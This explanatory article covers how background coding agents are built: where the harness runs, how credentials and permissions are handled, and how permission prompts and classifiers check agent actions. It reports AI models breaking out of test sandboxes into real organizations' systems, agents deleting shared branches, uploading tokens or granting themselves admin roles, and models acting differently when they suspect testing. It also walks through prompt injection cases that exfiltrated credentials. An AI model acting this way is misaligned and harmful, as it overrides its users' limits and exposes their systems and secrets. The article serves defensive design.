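# Where a background coding agent reasons and where it runs code: architecture, secrets and permissions

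## How a background coding agent carries out a task

A background coding agent is software that uses a large language model to work on a programming task unattended on a remote machine and return a proposed change to the code. Vendors also call it a cloud agent. The change normally arrives as a pull request, a page on a code-hosting site such as GitHub where colleagues review the altered lines and decide whether to merge them into the shared code. Cognition, a San Francisco startup, unveiled Devin, one of the first such products, in March 2024 (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic now sell competing products. The notes to Latent Space's mid-2026 podcast episode *The Age of Async Agents* list Shopify and Stripe among the companies that have built their own.

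To be useful, the agent has to do much of what a developer does, including running code and connecting to company systems. These abilities also let it do harm, so its designers have to decide what it is allowed to access. Much of that depends on an early choice of whether to run the program that drives the model on the same machine as the code the agent executes or on a different one.

### The parts

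The language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot open a file or start a program. A second piece of software, the harness, supplies these abilities. It sends the model a prompt, carries out the action requested in the model's reply, and sends back the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes this arrangement as a control loop around the model. People often call the model and its harness together the brain.

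*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, defines the harness as the software layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent, and counts the sandbox where code runs as part of it. Asking where to put the harness only makes sense if it is defined more narrowly, as the program that runs the loop, separate from the sandbox.

A tool call is the model's structured request for an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness offers a fixed list of tools and checks each call before carrying it out. In Raschka's account, it checks whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, the action needs a person's approval and the file path is inside the project. One of the tools can usually run arbitrary shell commands, so even a short list can allow a very wide range of actions.

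Those commands run on the execution machine, a container or virtual machine that also holds the agent's working copy of the code. Engineers call this machine the sandbox or the box. A separate service, often called the control plane, receives new tasks and starts and stops these machines.

The last part is the session log, an append-only record of the task's prompts, tool calls and results. The harness sends the model a condensed version of the log, because long test outputs and repeated file reads would soon fill the context window. It shortens long outputs, summarizes older events and keeps recent ones in more detail, as Raschka explains. The full log stays in storage so that the work can resume after an interruption.

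### One task, from bug report to pull request

Suppose a company keeps its billing code in a private repository, where only staff can read the files and their history of changes. A product manager notices that some discounted invoices are a cent too high. For example, three items at $3.33 each, less 10%, should come to $8.99, but the invoice shows $9.00. She describes the problem in the company's Slack chat, and an engineer tags the agent and asks for a fix.

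The control plane receives the message, opens a session log and starts an execution machine, which can be slow. Cognition co-founder Walden Yan told Latent Space that Devin first ran on ordinary rented virtual machines and could be unavailable for about ten minutes while one shut down and restarted. Builders now commonly start from a snapshot, a saved image of a machine with the necessary tools already installed. OpenInspect, an open-source background agent by Cole Murray, runs a team's setup script in advance and saves the result.

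The new machine needs a current copy of the billing code, so the agent clones the private repository. It then installs the libraries that the code depends on. Most are public, but the one containing the company's rounding rules is a private package on the company's own package server. In a journalist's trial for Journal du Net's *Devin, l'IA de code qui remplace (presque) totalement les développeurs*, Devin likewise set up a virtual machine, cloned the repository and installed the dependencies before it wrote any code.

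The loop begins when the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, a summary of the repository and the engineer's request. The model replies with a tool call to search the code for "discount". The harness checks the call, has the execution machine run the search, records the output in the log and sends it to the model. The model makes another call to open the file that the search found, which contains the fault. The code rounds each of the three discounted prices to $3.00 before adding them up, when it should round only the total. The model then calls a tool to edit the file.

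To check the fix, the agent runs the company's invoice tests, which read sample orders from a staging database (a test database that resembles the live product's). One test fails because it still checks for the old total. The harness returns the error message to the model, the model corrects the test with its next call, and the second run passes.

This bug is easy to test. Yan described harder cases to Latent Space, in which a change spans several services. The agent then has to start matching versions of all of them, and may have to sign in as an administrator or turn on a hidden feature before the changed code runs. Devin can return a video of such a test so the reviewer can see the feature working.

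Once the tests pass, the agent commits its edits, pushes them to a separate branch on the code host and opens a pull request. The control plane posts the link in Slack and puts the machine to sleep. If a reviewer asks for a change, the machine wakes and the harness resumes the task from the log.

Many tasks end without a pull request or with one that developers reject. In Cursor's data for June 2026, about a third of single-turn cloud-agent conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more turns. Developers merged 59% to 67% of the pull requests, with the lower rate for the longer conversations.

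The billing task needs four kinds of access:

| Access | What the agent does with it | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Read the private repository | Clones the billing code | Code host |
| Download the private package | Installs the rounding library | Company package server |
| Log in to the staging database | Runs the invoice tests | Database on the company's network |
| Write to the repository | Uploads a branch and opens the pull request | Code host |

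Each of the four requires a credential, such as a password or an access token, and a network route to the system. The harness also needs its own key to call the model provider. That key isn't used to fix the invoices, and whether it has to be on the execution machine depends on where the harness runs.

### Without anyone watching

If the same engineer had given the bug to an agent on a laptop, much of the setup would have been unnecessary, because a local agent inherits the working development environment of the machine's owner. In the cloud, the builders have to reconstruct that environment. *What we've learned building cloud agents*, Ma's account of Cursor's experience, reports that mistakes in it are hard to see. Often the agent's work gets slightly worse without any error message, and people blame the model.

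A laptop agent also has its user nearby to answer when it asks whether it may run a command. A cloud agent could wait hours for an answer, so Cursor's prompts encourage its cloud agents to act more autonomously than its local ones. The human check that Raschka lists among the harness's safeguards is therefore much less practical in a background agent, and safety depends more on the limits set before the task starts.

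Cloud tasks also run longer than local ones. According to Ma, they often take hours rather than minutes, and some take days or weeks. A model provider may have an outage or a machine may fail in that time, and the task must be able to continue afterward. Cognition launched Devin Bots in November 2026 for longer projects. Shao reports that a Bot divides a project among several Devin agents and oversees them for days or weeks.

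The last difference is that several people may use one agent. Murray told Latent Space that he built OpenInspect partly because his clients had been calling an agent from Slack whose sessions each belonged to the person who started them. A product manager could begin a task, but the engineers she asked for help could not open it. Shared sessions solve that problem, but they do not settle whose permissions the agent should have when two people with different rights both give it instructions. This question rarely arises on a laptop, where the agent normally uses the laptop owner's accounts. Shao writes that administrators set which repositories and tools each of Cognition's Bots can reach, and that the Bots run on cloud computers, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops.

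### How much code arrives this way

Cognition and Cursor both report that background agents now produce most of their own code. The Latent Space host said Devin made 16% of the commits across Cognition's repositories in January 2026 and 80% in March. Yan added, from memory, that the number of merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the engineering staff had grown by about 10%. In late May, Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) gave a figure of 89%, but this was a share of "code committed by our engineers", which may not be the same measure. Cognition attributed the rest to agents running locally.

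Cursor's figures are more consistent because they all measure the share of merged pull requests that came from cloud agents. Hogan and Saripalli, in *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, put this share at roughly one in ten in December 2025 and more than half by July 2026. Between those dates, the company reported 35% in February, according to @IT's *AIが「勝手に長時間」コードを書く時代へ Cursorが求める開発者像と普及への課題* (2026), and Ma later reported more than 40%.

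Both companies sell the product they are measuring, and as far as the published accounts show, nobody outside has audited these numbers. Both have also adapted their code to suit the agents. Hogan and Saripalli describe a command-line tool built to let agents start every service in Cursor's codebase, and an automated process that looks for faults in the agents' environment and proposes repairs. A company that has done none of this would probably see a lower share. Counting pull requests also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a month's redesign.

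GitHub, which also sells a coding agent, says agents started over 40% of pull requests on its platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). That came to about 110 million pull requests in the month, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), which cites the same GitHub study. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an outside tracker, found a lower share, with visible signs of an agent in 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. Its sample is small, and it misses agents that leave no public trace. Neither figure separates background agents from those on laptops. GitHub's closest comparison covers only its own product, where use of the background agent rose 230% in a year and use of the chat-based one rose 85%.

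### In the box or out of the box

Yan and Murray discussed where the harness should run in their Latent Space conversation. Murray said that people typically describe the options as the harness "in the box" or "out of the box", where the box is the execution machine. Yan described the second option as separating the brain from the machine, and Murray likened the sandbox in that design to the hands.

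When the harness is in the box, it runs the invoice tests as an ordinary local process, reads the output and sends it over the internet to the model provider. When the harness is out of the box, it runs on a separate server, sends the test command over the network to the execution machine and receives the output the same way. In both cases the tests run on the execution machine, and the model usually runs on its provider's servers. Engineers who talk about putting the "agent" in the box generally mean the harness.

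The billing task needs the same four kinds of access in either design, but the designs differ in what else is on the machine where the agent's commands run. In the first design, that machine also holds the harness, its working state and, unless the builders arrange otherwise, every credential the harness uses. In the second, the machine can hold just the code and whatever secrets someone has chosen to put on it.

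Working systems differ in where they run the harness. Cognition has kept Devin's harness off the execution machine from the start. Cursor also runs its loop outside the agent's virtual machine, in Temporal, a system that keeps long programs going through failures. OpenInspect runs its harness on the execution machine, but Murray told Latent Space that he considers running it elsewhere better, though more complex, and that he will probably move it in the long term.

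## Why the agent's reach is limited

An agent that can fix the invoices can also damage the billing system. The token that lets it upload a branch may also let it delete other people's branches, and the login it uses to test against a database may let it empty that database. Designers usually follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job needs. How strictly to apply it depends on how often agents go wrong and how much harm they can do.

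### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the dangers by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

A user may, out of malice or carelessness, tell the agent to do something harmful. An engineer in a hurry might tell the billing agent to bypass a check that keeps failing, or to run a destructive command he doesn't understand. The model may refuse, but models differ in how often they do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tests left out the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

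The model can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates overeager behavior from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake might delete a shared database that it mistook for a test copy. A model could in principle pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Rashidi's survey of coding-agent security research, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

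Better models do not clearly remove this problem. Anthropic says its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. Its engineers have seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task.

Outsiders can attack the software around the agent, as they would any other program. They can also use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This can work because the model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. In the billing task, the attacker's text could be in the bug report or in the README of one of the public libraries.

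A careless engineer, an overeager model or a poisoned README can each lead the agent to send the database password to a stranger's server. None of them can leak it from the execution machine if it was never there. Builders can keep the password off that machine with a credential proxy, a service outside the machine that adds the real password to the agent's requests.

### Chance times damage

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access.

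Suppose, with invented numbers, that the billing agent goes badly wrong in one task out of 1,000 and can reach the live billing database, which would cost $2 million to rebuild. The expected loss is $2,000 per task. A better model that fails half as often reduces this to $1,000. Giving the original model access to only the staging database, which would cost $5,000 to rebuild, reduces it to $5. To achieve the same reduction without limiting access, a model would have to fail only once in 400,000 tasks.

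Training and instructions make failure less likely by changing what the model tends to do. Access limits mostly reduce the damage when the model does fail, even in ways nobody foresaw. Rashidi likewise points out that a well-behaved model can still run a dangerous command if the surrounding system permits it, and that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the system refuses the action.

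Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made agents less likely to fail, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing because companies give agents more access. A year earlier, its engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. They now routinely grant that access because it makes the agent more useful.

Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is a simplification. Nobody knows either number well for a real company, and a company cannot average out a loss that would put it out of business, which is another reason to limit the worst possible loss.

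Limits can also block useful work, since an agent with no database login cannot run the invoice tests. Some limits are also much weaker than they look. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Such a list leaves the agent's access in place, so it works only if it covers every way of misusing that access. Taking away the credential is more reliable because it removes the access itself.

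### Asking a person, or another model

A person could check each of the agent's actions before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

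Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

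The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. But other evidence supports the result. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions begin with the permission checks switched off. In 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, the writer, who sells a background agent, admits to running Claude Code this way after tiring of pressing enter every 30 seconds.

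One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code work freely within limits on files and network connections, so the user is asked only when the agent tries to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, but this figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

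Another remedy is to have a second model check the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode sends each potentially risky action to a classifier, which allows or blocks it. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, based on 52 real cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The classifier missed about nine of these (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

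Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) probably hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

Auto mode did better in later tests, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response. These tests used different actions, so they do not show a steady improvement from 83%, but they suggest that a classifier catches far more dangerous actions than a tired user does. It still misses some, and the harm those can do depends on what the agent can access.

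### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adjust to what had failed.

Even a 0.1% success rate can matter, because a background agent may read a great deal of outside text. If an attack has probability p of succeeding each time the agent reads one, and these exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and n at 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

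Attacks are independent if the failure of one does not change the odds for the next. Anthropic's own numbers can be used to test whether attacks are independent, as can the older ones for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
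| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The Opus 4.7 row proves little by itself because its 0.1% is rounded. A true rate of 0.055% would also round to 0.1%, and it would give a 5.4% chance of success within 100 independent attempts, which matches the measurement. The Opus 4.5 figures are precise enough to show that the attempts are not independent. If they were, the attacker would almost always have succeeded within 100 attempts, but the attacker failed more than a third of the time.

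A likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If 5% of situations were vulnerable, with a 2% chance of success per attempt, and the rest were completely safe, the average would still be 0.1% per attempt. But after 100 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only 4.3% of situations, and more attempts could never raise that above 5%.

The 63% is therefore probably an overestimate if the same few attacks keep coming back, but it is more accurate if the agent meets many different attacks in many different settings. The calculation also covers only attacks, and most files an agent reads contain none. Even a much lower chance would be unacceptable if one successful attack could destroy the company's live data.

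Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to the September card for Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while those hidden in material that an agent reads, such as web pages and code repositories, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

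Gray Swan also publishes a comparison of models, which it says it funds itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of a compromise across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models were close to the best. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper or open model could greatly raise its risk without changing anything else.

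The best published result comes from combining a model with other safeguards. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with its own automatic reviewer.

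Zero successes in 720 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even if all the attempts were independent, and ten runs of the same scenario are probably not independent. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who practiced on the current models might do better.

### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

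Many of these defenses compare what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed how this can fail. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a Claude Code prompt, and the employee ran it. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

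The safeguards checked for actions that departed from the user's wishes. The user had supplied the instructions himself, so there were none to detect. Nothing in the session showed that he did not know what he had asked for. Anthropic's engineers add that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The 24 out of 25 result comes from repeated runs of a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often phishing of this kind would work in general. But the reason for the failure applies more widely, because a system that judges intent has only the user's typed words as evidence, and an attacker may control those words.

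Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the upload, either by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing connection. It has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that auto mode is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. The classifier no longer has to judge whether the user intended such an upload, but it still has to recognize that the upload would send secrets out. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

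After the exercise, the team shared the working attack prompt in the company's Slack. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, which meant they might find the prompt. A background agent that takes its tasks from Slack, like the one in the billing example, is exposed in the same way.

### Failures during testing

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing how well their models could hack. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Any single barrier can have such a flaw, so engineers put others behind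 it.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during an evaluation involving an outside company's test environment, and had then gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models could do this because nothing blocked connections to systems outside the test.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some involving US government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around the limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but the agents in these cases could act on live websites as well as read them.

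These incidents show what a capable model can do once it has a network connection. They don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same, because a hacking test asks the model to break into systems, unlike a bug report about invoices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the greater uncertainty that the incidents had caused.

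In November, Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation in which six Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful but forbidden resources within reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused those resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

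The improvement was also large in a harsher test, in which most tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 more often generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict, so some of the improvement may not carry over.

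### Failures in ordinary work

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which Claude agents used by its employees went beyond their instructions. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code host. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

These agents probably had more access than their tasks needed. A token that could write only to the agent's own branch would have protected the other branches. With a credential proxy, the agent would have had no GitHub token to upload, and an agent with a login only for the staging database could not have accessed the live one.

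The frequency of such cases is harder to establish. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% among those in auto mode. Both rates are presumably much lower across ordinary sessions, since this sample included only flagged ones. The comparison between modes is also uncertain, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

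In another internal case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. If the agent's credentials had not allowed it to grant administrator roles, the attempt would have failed even without the classifier.

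## Running the harness inside the execution machine

Narrower credentials help only if the wrong programs can't get them. When the harness runs on the execution machine, it shares that machine with the repository's code, that code's dependencies and every command the model requests. Builders often run all of these under one user account, and an operating system does little to separate one user's programs from each other. Builders also commonly pass passwords in environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts. On Linux, a process can normally read the environment variables of any other process under its account. It can also read and change any file the account owns.

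### The billing task on one machine

Suppose the company runs the whole billing task under one account, with the task's credentials in environment variables. The control plane starts the machine, and the harness starts with the engineer's request, the model API key, and the credentials for the code host, package server and staging database. Any process under the account can now read all of these, but so far only programs the builders chose are running.

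Git then uses the repository token to clone the billing code. Some setups put the token in the repository's URL, which Git saves in a plain text file inside the clone. Anyone who copies the token can usually use it from any computer until it expires.

The risk rises when the agent installs the libraries, because that is when code written by outsiders first runs. Many package managers let a library run its own script during installation, so a malicious library can attack without manipulating the model. Its script can read the model key, the repository token and the database login, and send them to an outside server if the network allows it. If the account running the script can write to the harness's program files, the script can also replace them, and the altered harness will run at the next start.

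To look for "discount", the harness runs a search program on its own disk. It opens and edits the invoice file directly and adds each step to the session log, which is another local file. Any process under the same account can read that log, including any source code and test data in it. Such a process can also rewrite the log, because nothing except the harness's own behavior makes it append-only. If a process inserted a false entry, the harness could later send it to the model as part of the session history, and an engineer investigating the task would read it too.

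The tests run the company's code and all its libraries, and that code can access the staging login. Then the agent pushes its branch, using a token that can write to the repository. The machine's disk keeps its files when the control plane puts the machine to sleep, so a replaced harness file or a saved token will still be there when a reviewer's comment wakes it.

Ordinary file permissions do not protect the harness's keys from the commands it runs. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code on Linux keeps its API keys in a file that only the owner's account can read. This keeps out other users, but Claude Code's commands normally run under the owner's account, so they can read the file too. Builders can run the agent's commands under a second account that has no rights over the harness's files or processes. That protection fails if a command can become root, the account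 with full control of the machine, and agents often need root to install system packages.

### Why builders put it there

The design saves a lot of engineering. The first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running customers' long tasks, kept the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, this let the harness edit files through direct calls to the operating system, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. An interface between two machines must specify how to send a command, return a long output, report a timeout and recover from a dropped connection.

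Luzzardi gives a fuller list of merits in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, although his company, Mendral, chose the opposite design. Everything shares one container, one filesystem and one lifetime, so stopping the container stops the whole task. Existing command-line harnesses also run unchanged. Programs such as Claude Code were written for laptops and use local files, including skills (instructions the model reads when it needs them) and memories (notes it keeps for later tasks). New features in these programs usually depend on local files too. Mendral has to adapt each new feature to its own system, and Luzzardi calls the loss of standard Claude Code "a real cost".

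With local files, a shell command and the harness's own file-reading tool also find the same skills and memories in the same place, which is not always true at Mendral. Murray told Latent Space that keeping all of the agent's state on the machine gives its builders less to track.

Murray's own OpenInspect follows this pattern. A diagram in appsumo's *Background Agents*, a copy of the project's README, shows that each session's sandbox contains OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, a supervisor program, and a bridge to the control plane. OpenInspect keeps the session database and the stream of events outside the sandbox, in the control plane, which runs on a different company's servers.

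ModernRelay's *Background Agents*, a later copy, has the same layout but adds a database of repository secrets to the control plane. The secrets usually still have to be sent to the execution machine, because the harness running there needs them. The risk is considerable with OpenInspect, because the GitHub credential it uses to clone and push code covers every repository on which the company has installed its GitHub app.

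Murray modeled OpenInspect on Inspect, an internal agent at the financial software company Ramp. According to Modal's *Running background agents in production*, Inspect also runs OpenCode inside the sandbox, next to the databases and other services that an engineer would have on a laptop. In the same article, a Ramp engineer says the first version took him only a few days. Modal rents out the sandboxes, so it has reason to publish such a story, but Murray also says he built his version quickly. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* says running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes, but warns that it puts the harness inside the same boundary as the commands the model chooses.

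### What went wrong at Anthropic

Anthropic's single-container design became a problem once customers depended on it. Each container held its session's log, so when a container failed, the session was lost.

A container that stopped responding was almost as bad. Engineers could see only its event stream, where a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container. But containers often held users' data, which Anthropic says left its engineers essentially unable to debug them.

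The code that Claude generated also ran on the same machine as credentials, so a prompt injection attack only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic objected that this relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and that such assumptions become less safe as the models improve.

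The harness also could not call the model until its container was ready, so even a session that never ran a command had to wait for the repository to be cloned. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

Anthropic published this account to explain the replacement it now sells, and the account gives no figures for how often containers failed. The faults it describes are still specific enough to be useful, and several can be fixed without moving the harness. If the harness copies each log entry to an outside database, the record survives when the container fails. Better monitoring could distinguish a crashed machine from a software bug without showing anyone a user's files.

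Running the harness inside the execution machine has other drawbacks. The harness can't start until the machine does, and it shares the machine with untrusted code. Luzzardi adds that nobody can suspend the machine to save money while the agent waits for the model or a long test run, because the harness is running on it.

### The Cowork exception

Security can also be a reason to keep the harness inside. Anthropic once did this for Claude Cowork, a desktop application that does general office work with a user's files. Few of its users can judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. It ran Claude in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access a workspace folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed outside in the computer's keychain.

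At first, Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine too. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. An injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. In Cowork, no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so an attacker had no such program to manipulate.

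Under this arrangement, Cowork did not work at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still reply and help find the fault. It judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controlled which files and network addresses the agent's code could reach.

This judgment holds up well for prompt injection. A misled model can only request tool calls, and if its commands still run in the virtual machine, they reach the same files as before. The keychain was never in the virtual machine, so the move exposed no new credentials to those commands.

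It holds up less well against flaws in the harness, which has to read files that an attacker may have written and can mishandle them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three Claude Code vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code started up and ran a command that an attacker had put in a repository's settings file. Anthropic fixed these flaws, and they were not in Cowork. But a similar flaw in a loop outside the virtual machine could expose everything in the user's account, whereas in a loop inside it, the attacker would get only that machine. The old design also had no outside program that could grant exceptions. The new design does have an outside program, and its safety depends on Anthropic never giving that program the power to grant them.

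Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer, which matters at least as much for Cowork's isolation. These servers are small programs that connect Claude to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic had found them hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some needed to work with programs outside it. Administrators choose which servers to allow, but a misled model can still call the allowed servers' tools, and the virtual machine does not confine what those tools do.

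Running the loop inside the virtual machine also created a security risk. The loop had to call Anthropic's API, so the network filter had to allow that traffic. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the workspace could exploit this access. The file contained an attacker's API key and hidden instructions, which Claude followed by uploading other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic responded with a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token. With the loop outside, the virtual machine no longer needs API access for model calls, and blocking that access would stop this kind of theft altogether.

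"Minimal" therefore seems fair for code that a misled model runs but too generous for faults in the harness, and Anthropic supports it with reasoning rather than test results. The argument for keeping the loop inside the execution machine is also weaker for background agents than for desktop ones, because the alternative is a server that the agent's builders can lock down rather than somebody's personal computer. The argument still applies to some extent, because a flaw in a server that handles many customers could expose all of them.

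### Leaving the credentials out

An intermediate design runs the harness on the execution machine but keeps valuable credentials elsewhere. A standard harness still works because its files and commands are local. Git and other programs receive a placeholder or a limited, session-only credential, which a credential proxy replaces with the real one.

Claude Code's hosted cloud sessions run the harness this way. They have been generally available since September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* indicates that the harness runs on the session's virtual machine. A setup script prepares the machine before Claude Code launches, and Claude Code then runs the project's own startup commands there. For companies that run cloud sessions on their own hardware, Anthropic states explicitly that a program called a runner clones the repository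 and starts a Claude Code process on the company's machine.

In the hosted version, the GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers, and the virtual machine holds a short-lived credential for that one session. If a command prints the variable that would normally hold a GitHub token, the output is usually just "proxy-injected". Signing keys also stay outside the virtual machine, as do any other keys that users store as what Anthropic calls network secrets. The table compares these sessions with the billing task traced above.

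| | Billing task with everything in the box | Claude Code's hosted cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | On the machine | On the machine |
| GitHub token | On the machine | On Anthropic's servers |
| Other keys | On the machine | Outside if stored as network secrets, on the machine if set as environment variables |
| Conversation history | On the machine | Restored to a new machine if the old one is gone |
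| Connection to the model provider | Open | Open, even with network access switched off |

Users can undo some of this protection. Setting a GitHub token as an ordinary environment variable puts it back on the machine, where any command can read it.

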